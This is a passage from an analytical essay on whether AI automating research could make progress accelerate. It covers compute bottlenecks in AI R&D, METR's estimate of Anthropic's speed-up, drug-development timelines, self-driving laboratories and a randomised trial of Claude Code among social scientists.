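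How much the need for computing power limits progress depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labour and compute. Good researchers can save compute by choosing experiments carefully or testing ideas on small models first. If an idea still needs a large test, more researchers won't help without more chips.

### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and research compute for its purposes. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more compute per employee. A company that needs them in fixed proportions will hardly change its mix. This gives the equation

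ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and r is the price of compute.

The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, was 2.58. At that value, companies use about 380 times as much compute per employee when the price of compute falls tenfold relative to wages. An elasticity this high would make labour and compute strong substitutes, so a company with many AI agents could make rapid progress even with few chips for experiments.

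Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which experiments must get larger as the best models do, because a result from a small model may not hold for a large one. They replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, measured as research compute divided by the company's training compute. The estimate of σ then fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

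Both results reflect a fall in wages' share of spending. As compute became much cheaper relative to staff, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, which suggests that they were using it to replace labour. But the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, because models grew faster than compute prices fell. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments instead of shifting spending towards staff, which suggests that they could not easily have managed with fewer experiments.

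Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. The data contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and some wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies a much higher ratio.

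Assuming the wrong ratio would not affect either estimate if the true ratio were constant, because the error would change only the constant in the equation. If the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The second estimate is especially vulnerable, since a fixed ratio implies that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed. The first estimate also depends on the method used to calculate compute prices. An alternative method gives a σ of 0.89, which makes labour and compute weak complements instead of substitutes.

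### A trial that could decide

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare the teams' progress. Using agents as the extra labour would be cheaper than hiring people. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

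The differences between teams would have to be large. Suppose labour and compute have equal weight, and a team gets more labour but no more compute. Its research effort would rise as follows:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Twice the labour | Ten times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.5 times | 4.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| Close to 0 | no gain | no gain |

Research progress is hard to measure, so a trial that only doubled labour might not distinguish a σ of 2.58 from one of 0.5. Increasing labour tenfold would make the difference obvious. A company couldn't hire ten times as many researchers for a trial, but it could give some teams ten times as many agents.

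The trial would also have to cover models of different sizes, because small experiments remain useful as models grow in one of Whitfill and Wu's two versions but not in the other. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider the evidence mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and further research might make these extrapolations more accurate, but small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales.

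### When AI progress speeds itself up

A better AI model can do more and better research for its developer, including work on the next model, whereas a faster way to describe snails doesn't produce more taxonomists. If the gain from each round is large enough, progress keeps accelerating even when the company adds no people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. Chan and colleagues, who include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, use "intelligence explosion" for a dramatic case in which advances that would have taken years take months or less.

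Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% rise in another. The condition is

return to research × response of research effort to AI capabilities × response of AI capabilities to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers find ways to reach the same capabilities with less training compute. A 1% gain in efficiency makes models more capable, and those models add to research effort, which produces further efficiency gains. If the further gains exceed 1%, each round of gains is larger than the last.

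Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. They assume both triple every year, which gives a return of 1. They put the response of capabilities to efficiency at about 6.5, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The remaining elasticity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

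Nobody has measured that elasticity directly. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate, starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Reaching it would have required roughly a tenfold gain.

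The other two elasticities are better measured, but still uncertain. The figure of 6.5 assumes algorithmic improvements help small and large models equally, but some evidence suggests they help large models more. Estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold to tenfold, partly because they cover different things. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while research effort triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which is below the rough estimate of 9%.

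There are also reasons to think 9% is too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and engineers' labour is only one part of research effort. On balance, the data suggest that acceleration was not yet self-sustaining, but they don't rule out that it was. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect of each extra point to grow as models improve.

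Even if AI progress passed the threshold, it might not stay there. Agents that optimise the code running on AI chips may soon run out of improvements, because code that already achieves half of a chip's maximum speed can only get twice as fast. Progress would then depend on parts of the system where agents are less useful. Acceleration could also be limited to tasks that can be scored automatically, such as programming and mathematics. AI companies would then report large gains while agents remained poor at many tasks in other fields.

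### More efficient agents and more capable ones

Better AI can help research by doing more work per chip on tasks that AI already performs, or by taking over tasks that previously needed people. Tadepalli calls the first efficiency and the second capability, and finds that self-sustaining acceleration requires both.

Improving efficiency alone runs into the same limit as faster machines do in Jones's model, because people still have to do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, agents can do more kinds of work, but the company has to spread the same computing power over all of them. Writing better code at the same cost counts as an efficiency gain under this definition, because it raises output on a task that AI could already do.

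Efficiency and capability have separate tests, each based on how much improvement a doubling of cumulative research effort brings. The test for efficiency is whether it at least doubles too. Tadepalli estimates that it rises about 2.1-fold, a return of 1.07, just above the threshold of 1. For capability, he estimates a return of 3.45 from the trend in METR's time horizons and the spread of task lengths in METR's test set. In his baseline, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. This assumes that a task's length determines whether an agent can do it, which is doubtful given the uneven record of OpenAI's agents.

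The ranges are wide, from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli simulated many combinations of plausible inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The finding that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations is more reliable. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove about 45% of the uncertainty, more than learning all the other inputs together.

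Tadepalli's model includes the compute that runs agents but not the compute for experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, progress could stall even if both of Tadepalli's conditions held, because agents could have too few chips to test their ideas.

Time could also be a limit. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more, although developers can also improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) examines the "generation time", the time it takes for one improvement to help produce the next. In many models of an intelligence explosion, capabilities become infinite at a particular date. Ord shows that this can't happen unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. If each generation takes at least three months, there can be at most four a year, however large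 the gain from each.

### Code written and software shipped

Software development offers more direct evidence, because AI tools are in wide use and programmers leave detailed records. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI than without it. They thought they had been 20% faster, according to *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*. The tools tested are now well out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

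METR's follow-up study found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). METR thinks these figures are too low, because developers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part and risk having to work without it. Self-reported gains are much higher. Technical workers METR surveyed in 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain.

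A larger study followed the effects from code to finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, analysed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone. Adopting all three had these effects:

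| Measure of output | Level after adoption, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers wrote 17 times as much code but released only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. Their results fit an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. If AI output and human effort had equal weight at some stage, an unlimited supply of AI-written code would raise that stage's output by 26%.

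The developers chose when to adopt the tools, so some of the measured gain could reflect new projects they were about to start anyway. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI and looking for differences in activity before adoption. An earlier field experiment also provides a comparison for the autocomplete estimates. The pattern of shrinking gains seems more reliable than the exact figures. The study provides little evidence about software that companies write for internal use, which includes most of the code in an AI laboratory.

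In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose overall, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not. A growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The additional apps may have been poor, or users may need longer to find the good ones.

Companies can also find it hard to tell how much value AI adds to their own software work. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes an organisation whose AI-written code grew from about four million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, a 45-fold increase. One of its staff could tell that the AI tool was doing something but had no way to work out how much value it added.

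These results don't carry over directly to AI research. A researcher can run an experiment without preparing it for the public, and this avoids some of the human stages that delay a software release. But the experiment needs compute, and it may show that the idea was wrong.

### How much faster one AI company has become

At Anthropic, too, code output has risen more than the pace of progress. Engineers each added about eight times as many lines of code per day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to company figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Self-reported productivity rose fourfold. The best outside estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before.

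According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Under Amdahl's law, making 26% of the work instant would speed up the whole by a factor of only 1.35. Any larger gain would have to come from speeding up the other 74%, either with AI's help or by moving people and money to it.

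The outside estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. They compared recent progress on well-specified tasks with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. METR estimates an overall acceleration of about two times, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

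The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this guess substantially uncertain.

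Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

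In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's figures that AI alone has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. This matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). The same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.4 for METR's range of 1.3 to 3, and 1.3 for the estimate that includes all developers.

If overall progress became 1.7 times as fast, the software research that agents do must have sped up by more, because some progress comes from using more chips. Tadepalli uses an estimate that better software accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizons. If the same share applies here and the contribution from chips kept its usual pace, software progress must have become about 2.5 times as fast.

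If that is roughly right, it is evidence against a σ close to zero in AI research, at least at today's scale, because extra AI labour would have achieved little if experiments had been the only constraint. Agents may also have got more from each experiment, for example by catching errors before a long run began. Either way, the extra labour was useful, as the copying argument requires, though it might become less useful if the number of agents grew much faster than the compute for experiments.

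METR's assessment was the biggest reason Lifland and colleagues shortened their forecasts. They all now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November was less than 4% under the most aggressive version of their model. Such a large surprise is a good reason to change a forecast, but it also suggests caution about the new one, which still relies partly on the same model.

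Even a large speed-up may not sustain itself. If AI makes research 1.7 times as fast and the factor stays there, progress is faster but no longer accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues' condition requires the speed-up to keep growing without additional people or chips. One assessment can't show that this is happening, particularly at a company whose supply of chips is also growing. METR would need to repeat its measurements over time and separate the effect of better AI from that of more compute.

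## Laboratory science and medicine, where experiments take time

An AI company can test more ideas by buying more chips, but many experiments in biology and medicine depend on cells, animals or patients and take just as long however much a laboratory spends. Drug development is a good case for examining how much of this time AI agents could save, because researchers have estimated each stage's length, cost and failure rate.

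### From a target to an approved drug

A drug project usually starts with a target, such as a protein involved in a disease. Chemists look for compounds that act on it, improve the best ones and test them in cells and animals. *How we discover our innovative medicines* (2023), an outline of the process by the pharmaceutical company Boehringer Ingelheim, gives 4 to 5 years for discovery, 6 to 8 for development (mostly trials in people) and 1 to 2 for registration with regulators. Only one or two of every 10,000 substances that laboratories make reach patients.

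Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, estimated averages for each stage from laboratory and animal testing onwards, using data from 2000 to 2018:

| Stage | Months until the next stage | Cost per drug | Chance of moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 31 | $12 million | 68% |
| Phase 1 trials (safety, about 50 people each) | 17 | $7 million | 60% |
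| Phase 2 trials (first signs of benefit, about 235 people) | 27 | $21 million | 36% |
| Phase 3 trials (confirmation, about 630 people) | 26 | $89 million | 66% |
| Review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 16 | $3 million | 88% |

Together, the stages take almost ten years, and 8.5% of the candidates that enter the first stage are approved. A successful drug costs about $173 million, including studies after approval. The cost rises to $516 million when failures are included, and to $879 million after also adding the return the money could have earned elsewhere.

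Other estimates of the time are longer. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* cites an average of 10.5 years from phase 1 to approval between 2011 and 2020, against 7.2 years in the table. Most of the gap probably arises because Sertkaya and colleagues measure from the start of one phase to the start of the next, and phases overlap.

Success rates also differ greatly between diseases. 4.1% of cancer drugs win approval, compared with 15.5% of drugs against infections. One plausible reason is that tests in a dish show fairly well whether a drug kills bacteria, but are much less reliable for predicting whether a cancer drug will shrink a tumour in a patient.

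### Faster desk work or better choices

Agents could speed up reading, molecule design, data analysis and applications to regulators. If we guess that this desk work takes up half of discovery, a tenth of development and half of registration, we can estimate the time saved. At the midpoints of Boehringer Ingelheim's ranges, a drug takes 13 years. Making all the desk work instant would save 2.25 + 0.7 + 0.75 = 3.7 years, so the process would be 1.4 times as fast. If all of discovery and registration were instant, including the laboratory work, seven years of development would remain and the process would be 1.9 times as fast.

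Saving 3.7 years brings each drug to patients sooner, but it doesn't by itself produce more drugs. If companies can afford to start trials of 100 candidates a year, about 12.5 will eventually win approval at the rates in the table, whether their discovery took five years or a week.

Better choices of what to test would change that number. Suppose failures became 20% less common at every stage from phase 1 onwards, so that 51% of drugs failed in phase 2 instead of 64%. The same 100 candidates would then yield 21.8 approved drugs instead of 12.5, an increase of 74%, because the improvements at the four stages multiply.

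The gain is smaller if the budget is fixed instead of the number of candidates, because more drugs would reach phase 3, where trials cost the most. If the same 20% cut also applies to laboratory and animal tests, I calculate that spending per approved drug would fall from about $454 million to $310 million, excluding capital costs and post-approval studies.

The same money would then pay for 46% more drugs. In *AI in drug discovery*, an essay for the OECD, Szalay estimates that cutting failures by 20% at every step would halve the cost of a project.

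Bender and Cortés-Ciriano (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, compared possible improvements at each stage and also concluded that success rates in trials matter more than speed or cost. They noted that AI work had focused mostly on how to make a given compound and much less on which compound to make.

The drug industry's history supports them. Szalay notes that laboratories can screen hundreds of thousands to millions of small molecules in a few days. Yet *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a review of alternatives to conventional drug testing, reports that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research has fallen about 80-fold in six decades. Much faster early-stage work did not prevent that fall, although Szalay finds that the cost per drug had roughly stabilised by the end of the 2010s.

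Speed alone is still valuable, because patients benefit from getting a good drug four years earlier and the cost of tying up capital accounts for more than $360 million of the $879 million.

### What AlphaFold and AI-designed drugs have changed

AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Scientists had good experimental structures for only a small subset of human proteins. Within months of publishing the system, its developers and their partners released predictions for all human proteins.

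Hill and Stein found that AlphaFold2's predictions shifted basic research towards proteins whose structures had been unknown. The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, estimated in 2025 that researchers who used AlphaFold2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. Early users may already have been unusually productive, but the result suggests that the predictions increased demand for laboratory work instead of replacing it.

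A protein's structure helps chemists find molecules that fit it, but doesn't show whether blocking the protein will help a patient. *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics*, a modelling study, describes the central problem of choosing drug targets as separating genes that cause a disease from those that don't. It argues that large studies of human genetic variation address this problem through their design. Agents can analyse such studies, but somebody first has to recruit the participants and sequence their DNA.

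Drugs designed with AI have reached trials, and their early record fits this account. In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in phase 1, well above the usual rate, but only about 40% in phase 2, close to the usual rate. AI seems to have helped chemists make safer molecules with better drug-like properties more than it helped them choose targets. The phase 2 sample was very small, so the next few trials could change this result.

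One of the most advanced examples is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target as well as to design the molecule, and went from choosing the target to phase 1 in less than 30 months. In a 71-patient trial published in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. These results are encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 patients, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years.

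The wider effect has been modest so far. In September 2026 the journalist Peter Hall reported in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI had not advanced drug discovery or experimental biology as quickly as mathematics.

Robin, an AI system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, proposed a drug for the dry form of age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease that blinds many older people. A laboratory could check whether such a system chooses drugs well by also testing two or three candidates that it ranked lower, as a reader commenting on Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* suggests. If those worked as often as the top ones, the ranking would add nothing. The same reader notes that Robin's proposed experiment called for one type of eye cell, but the laboratory running it used another because it was quicker to obtain.

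### Two thousand agents and one mouse-brain atlas

A study from October 2026 is the closest thing in biology to OpenAI's run on four thousand mathematics problems. It used data from an atlas of the mouse brain made by the company PerturbAI. The company had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disrupt 1,947 genes linked to disease and recorded how the activity of other genes changed. *Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq* (Wigdor, Rohani and colleagues, 2026) describes the atlas, which covers more than 7.7 million cells. The cells came from 74 mice (Orelli, 2026, *PerturbAI emerges from stealth with an atlas full of data*).

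OpenAI, PerturbAI and Scripps Research then set 1,946 agents to work on the data. Each agent analysed a part of the atlas and searched the literature for an explanation, and the system combined the results into a map that links genes, cell responses and possible mechanisms. The analysis took 32 minutes. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) reports that the agents cited more than 700 sources in the largest task, while a single agent cited 11.

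Nearly all of the speed came from running copies in parallel. If every agent worked for the full 32 minutes, they used about 1,040 agent-hours, or six weeks of nonstop work for a single agent. The researchers estimate that one person would need between several months and a year, but they assumed reading times rather than measuring them. A dozen biologists could also have divided the work.

Experts compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which system had written each one. They preferred the many-agent version in 45 of 60 judgments and the single-agent version in 10, with five ties. They considered novelty, supporting evidence, confidence and priority for follow-up, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026), a Chinese news report. This is decent evidence that dividing the work produced better reports than one agent could, but little evidence about how the reports compare with a human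 expert's or whether their explanations are true.

One lead in OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* is that disrupting the gene Dctn1 increased the activity of genes involved in making cholesterol, which could point to a link between cholesterol transport and the death of brain cells. Only experiments can confirm such a link, so the paper presents the system as a way to find promising leads for scientists.

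Torres (2026), in *No. 032*, a newsletter issue on AI in science, describes a test in which six language models filled in missing citations and favoured popular, older papers over recent, specialised ones. The papers were about language processing, but agents with the same bias could explain a new biological result using the genes that biologists already write about most.

PerturbAI needed months to make the atlas. If making it took four months, human analysis six, and testing the best leads twelve, instant analysis would shorten the project from 22 months to 16. Laboratories would also have many more leads to test in the same amount of time, and 41% of the scientists in a recent survey already report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

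### Laboratories that choose their next experiment

Self-driving laboratories try to speed up the testing as well. They connect software that chooses experiments to robots that carry them out, in a repeating loop:

1. The software proposes a batch of experiments, such as a set of chemical recipes.
2. Robots measure out the ingredients and run the reactions.
3. Instruments record the results.
4. The software updates its predictions and chooses the next batch.

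The choice in the last step has to balance recipes that look good against recipes that would teach the software something. A common rule scores each recipe as

predicted result + k × uncertainty

where a larger k favours exploration. Suppose one recipe has a predicted yield of 50%, give or take 2 points, and another 45%, give or take 10. If k is 1, they score 52 and 55, so the robots try the less promising recipe because it could turn out to be much better.

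Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes a loop of this kind, in which an OpenAI model designed experiments for Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory. The goal was to produce protein more cheaply outside living cells. The companies reported in early 2026 that the system had tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the protein's cost by 40%. People still handled reagents and improved the protocols. The task suited robots because the reactions take place in small wells and nothing has to grow.

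Better measurement can raise throughput too. In 2025, chemists at North Carolina State University ran reactions in a continuous stream and measured them every half-second instead of waiting for each one to finish. Their self-driving laboratory collected at least ten times as much data as earlier ones.

These gains cover a narrow range of work. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automation is mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, that work with animals is much harder to automate, and that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. A trained person still has to operate on a mouse or rescue a cell culture that has started to look wrong.

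Zitnik (2026) argues in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that biomedical tests are slow, expensive and only partly informative, so an AI system gets little feedback to learn from. In mathematics, by contrast, a program can check a candidate almost as soon as a model produces it. Gamble (2026) writes in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that in the physical sciences, checking a model's output means running an experiment.

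More robots also increase the number of tests per round, but not necessarily the number of rounds. A laboratory whose cells need a week to respond can complete at most 52 rounds a year, whether it tests 100 samples at a time or 10,000. Larger batches help if they let the software reach the answer in fewer rounds, but they can't help with questions that arise only from the previous round's results.

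### Which delays money can remove

Blekhman, a biologist, lists many of the delays that hold up biomedical research. They respond very differently to extra money and equipment:

| Delay | What sets its length | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Queue for a shared instrument | Number of machines | More machines |
| Grant decision, 12 to 18 months | Reviewers and procedures | Simpler procedures |
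| Recruiting patients | Eligible patients and clinics | More clinics, unless the disease is rare |
| Breeding mice with several mutations | About ten weeks per generation | A different experimental model |
| Finding out whether a drug slows dementia | Speed of the disease | An early sign that predicts the outcome |
| Detecting harm after ten years of use | Ten years | Nothing reliable |

Waiting in queues can take up a large part of the total time. The start-up Capable announced that it could go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. According to Blekhman, only one of the six parts of its platform designs drugs. The company also built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. He takes this as evidence that the speed did not come from AI. It is equally good evidence that a company with enough money can remove many delays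 that seem unavoidable at a university.

Enrolling more people can sometimes shorten a trial. Suppose a vaccine trial needs 150 infections among 15,000 people on placebo. If 1% of them are infected each month, the trial takes a month, and if 1% are infected each year, it takes a year. Doubling the number of participants halves either time. But a side effect that takes five years to develop won't appear in a one-year trial, however many people take part.

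For slow diseases, the best hope is a biomarker, a measurement such as a blood test that shows early whether a treatment is working. Szalay considers good biomarkers hard to find even with AI. Patients differ in their biochemistry, and a cancer patient who returns after treatment probably has a changed tumour, so each person provides only one clean observation. Researchers also have to wait for the outcome at least once to establish that a biomarker predicts it.

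### Fifty years of biology in five

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. This is roughly a tenfold acceleration, well above the three to four times that Anthropic's own model gives for laboratory fields. His list of limiting factors, which includes the speed of cells and the scarcity of data, covers much of what biologists raise as objections, so they disagree mostly about how far intelligence can get around these limits.

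Amodei expects AI to invent new research methods as well as run experiments. He argues that much of biology's progress comes from a few such methods, including CRISPR and cheap genome sequencing, with perhaps one major method discovered each year. The same scientists often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists knew of the bacterial system behind CRISPR for about 25 years before anyone turned it into a gene-editing tool.

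Amodei also thinks that trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work. Statistics partly supports this, because the number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size. A drug with twice the effect needs a quarter as many patients, so a phase 3 trial of 630 people could shrink to about 160, and recruitment would take much less time. However, no matter how well the drug works, a trial needs about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one in a thousand.

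His main example of a fast approval is the COVID vaccines, which took about nine months. The vaccines were extremely effective and the disease was spreading quickly, so the trials soon had enough infections to show that the vaccines worked. A drug to prevent dementia would have neither advantage to the same degree, at least until researchers found a reliable early marker.

Blekhman's main objection is based on Amdahl's law. If reading papers and generating hypotheses take up 5% of a project, making them 100 times as fast shortens it by less than 5%. He adds that work with cells and mice and reviews by ethics committees will take as long as before, and that institutions will have to change before the gains arrive. This is a strong case against expecting much from tools that only read and write, but a weaker one against Amodei's argument, because a new method can remove a slow step, as cheap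 sequencing did, and a better choice of target can avoid a failed trial.

Amodei himself doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into a single year, because experiments take a minimum amount of time and scientists have to repeat them a certain number of times to learn what they can't deduce.

For medicines, that minimum is long compared with Amodei's forecast. At the speeds Sertkaya and colleagues measured, a drug takes 7.2 years from the start of phase 1 to approval. A drug would have to enter trials in the first 2.8 years of a ten-year boom to reach patients before the boom ended, and no drug that entered trials during a five-year boom would reach them in time. Unless trials become much shorter, his tenfold acceleration could happen in the understanding of disease years before most of the resulting treatments reached patients.

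## What researchers produce when they are given AI

Anthropic and Amodei base the gains they expect for whole fields on models and forecasts. A more direct test is to give AI to some scientists but not to others and count what each group produces. Anthropic published a test of this kind in December 2026, and the measured gains were much smaller than the expected gains. Surveys and AI companies' usage records cover many more people, but they can't show what those people would have done without AI.

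### A trial with 960 social scientists

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes an experiment by Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers. In March they recruited 1,208 quantitative social scientists at American and Canadian universities. They separately followed 248 who already used coding agents, and randomly assigned 400 of the other 960 to receive a free two-month subscription, worth about $200, to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The remaining 560 formed the control group.

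The researchers assigned whole departments rather than individuals, according to 송's *클로드 코드 받은 연구자, 프로젝트는 14% 늘었지만 논문 성과는 뚜렷한 차이 없었다* (2026), a Korean news report. Colleagues who might teach each other to use the tool were therefore usually in the same group. The team registered its outcome measures in advance. After six months, 82% of the treated group and 79% of the control group answered the final survey, with these results:

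| Outcome over six months | Treated group compared with control group |
|---|---|
| Empirical projects started | 14% more |
| Papers posted, submitted or resubmitted | 3.5% more (95% interval: 6.4% fewer to 14.5% more) |
| Quality score of papers | 0.02 standard deviations higher |
| Estimated effort behind papers | 0.05 standard deviations higher |

Only the first difference is statistically distinguishable from zero. The effort score estimates how much work a competent team would have needed with 2022 tools. Claude Opus 5.5 graded the papers, and it might give higher scores to work that another Claude model had helped with. That bias would have raised the treated group's scores, but they hardly differed from the control group's.

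Papers may have risen by as much as projects did, since the interval runs up to 14.5%. With an interval this wide, the trial had about an 80% chance of detecting a 15% rise in papers and would usually have missed a 5% rise. The trial also lasted only six months, so most papers that appeared between March and September must have begun before it. For papers, it therefore mainly tested whether agents help people finish work already under way. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code*, points out that the extra projects could still become extra papers.

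The trial also measured the effect of offering the tool, and many people ignored the offer or found a similar tool elsewhere. At six months, 46% of the treated group used coding agents regularly, compared with 27% of the control group. After the free months ended, 31% of the treated group and 14% of the control group paid for the subscription themselves.

A further analysis estimates the effect of AI use itself. 雷峰网's *Anthropic 最新研究：AI 救不起科研？* (2026), a Chinese article on the trial, reports that free access raised average use by about 0.9 hours a day, and that about three extra hours a day corresponded to one more project in six months. Over 130 working days, that is nearly 400 hours of use per extra project. The same figures imply that researchers given free access started, on average, about 0.3 more projects than the two or so they would have started anyway.

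The tool helped mostly with the middle of a project. The treated group was more likely to use AI for cleaning data (34% against 25%), analysis (42% against 35%) and checking whether results held under different assumptions (39% against 28%). The two groups used AI for ideas and research design at similar rates. Among researchers without coding agents, 56% called access to data a moderate or major constraint and 49% said the same of writing, compared with 34% for data cleaning and coding. Although 55% of the treated group said coding had become faster or easier, only 6% said they had gained time to think or write.

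These answers fit the theory of bottlenecks described earlier, but the tool's design may also have mattered. The researchers suspect that a command-line interface leads people to ask an agent for code more than for help finding a data set or drafting a discussion. If so, a different interface might have helped with more of the work.

The 248 early adopters started 24% more projects than the control group and posted or submitted 27% more papers, with quality scores 0.28 standard deviations higher. But they had chosen to use agents, and productive researchers may be quicker to try new tools, so this comparison, unlike the one between randomised groups, can't show how much of the difference AI caused. The most promising result from the randomised groups is a 23.6% rise in papers among treated researchers who had previously spent more time coding than writing. The team had not registered that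 comparison in advance, so the result needs to be confirmed in another trial.

MIT's business school paid for the research, and Anthropic supplied the accounts and the computing for the analysis. Massenkoff works for Anthropic, and Wilmers took a paid post there during the study. These ties are less worrying because the result did not favour Anthropic's product.

### Seven hours a week and a longer backlog

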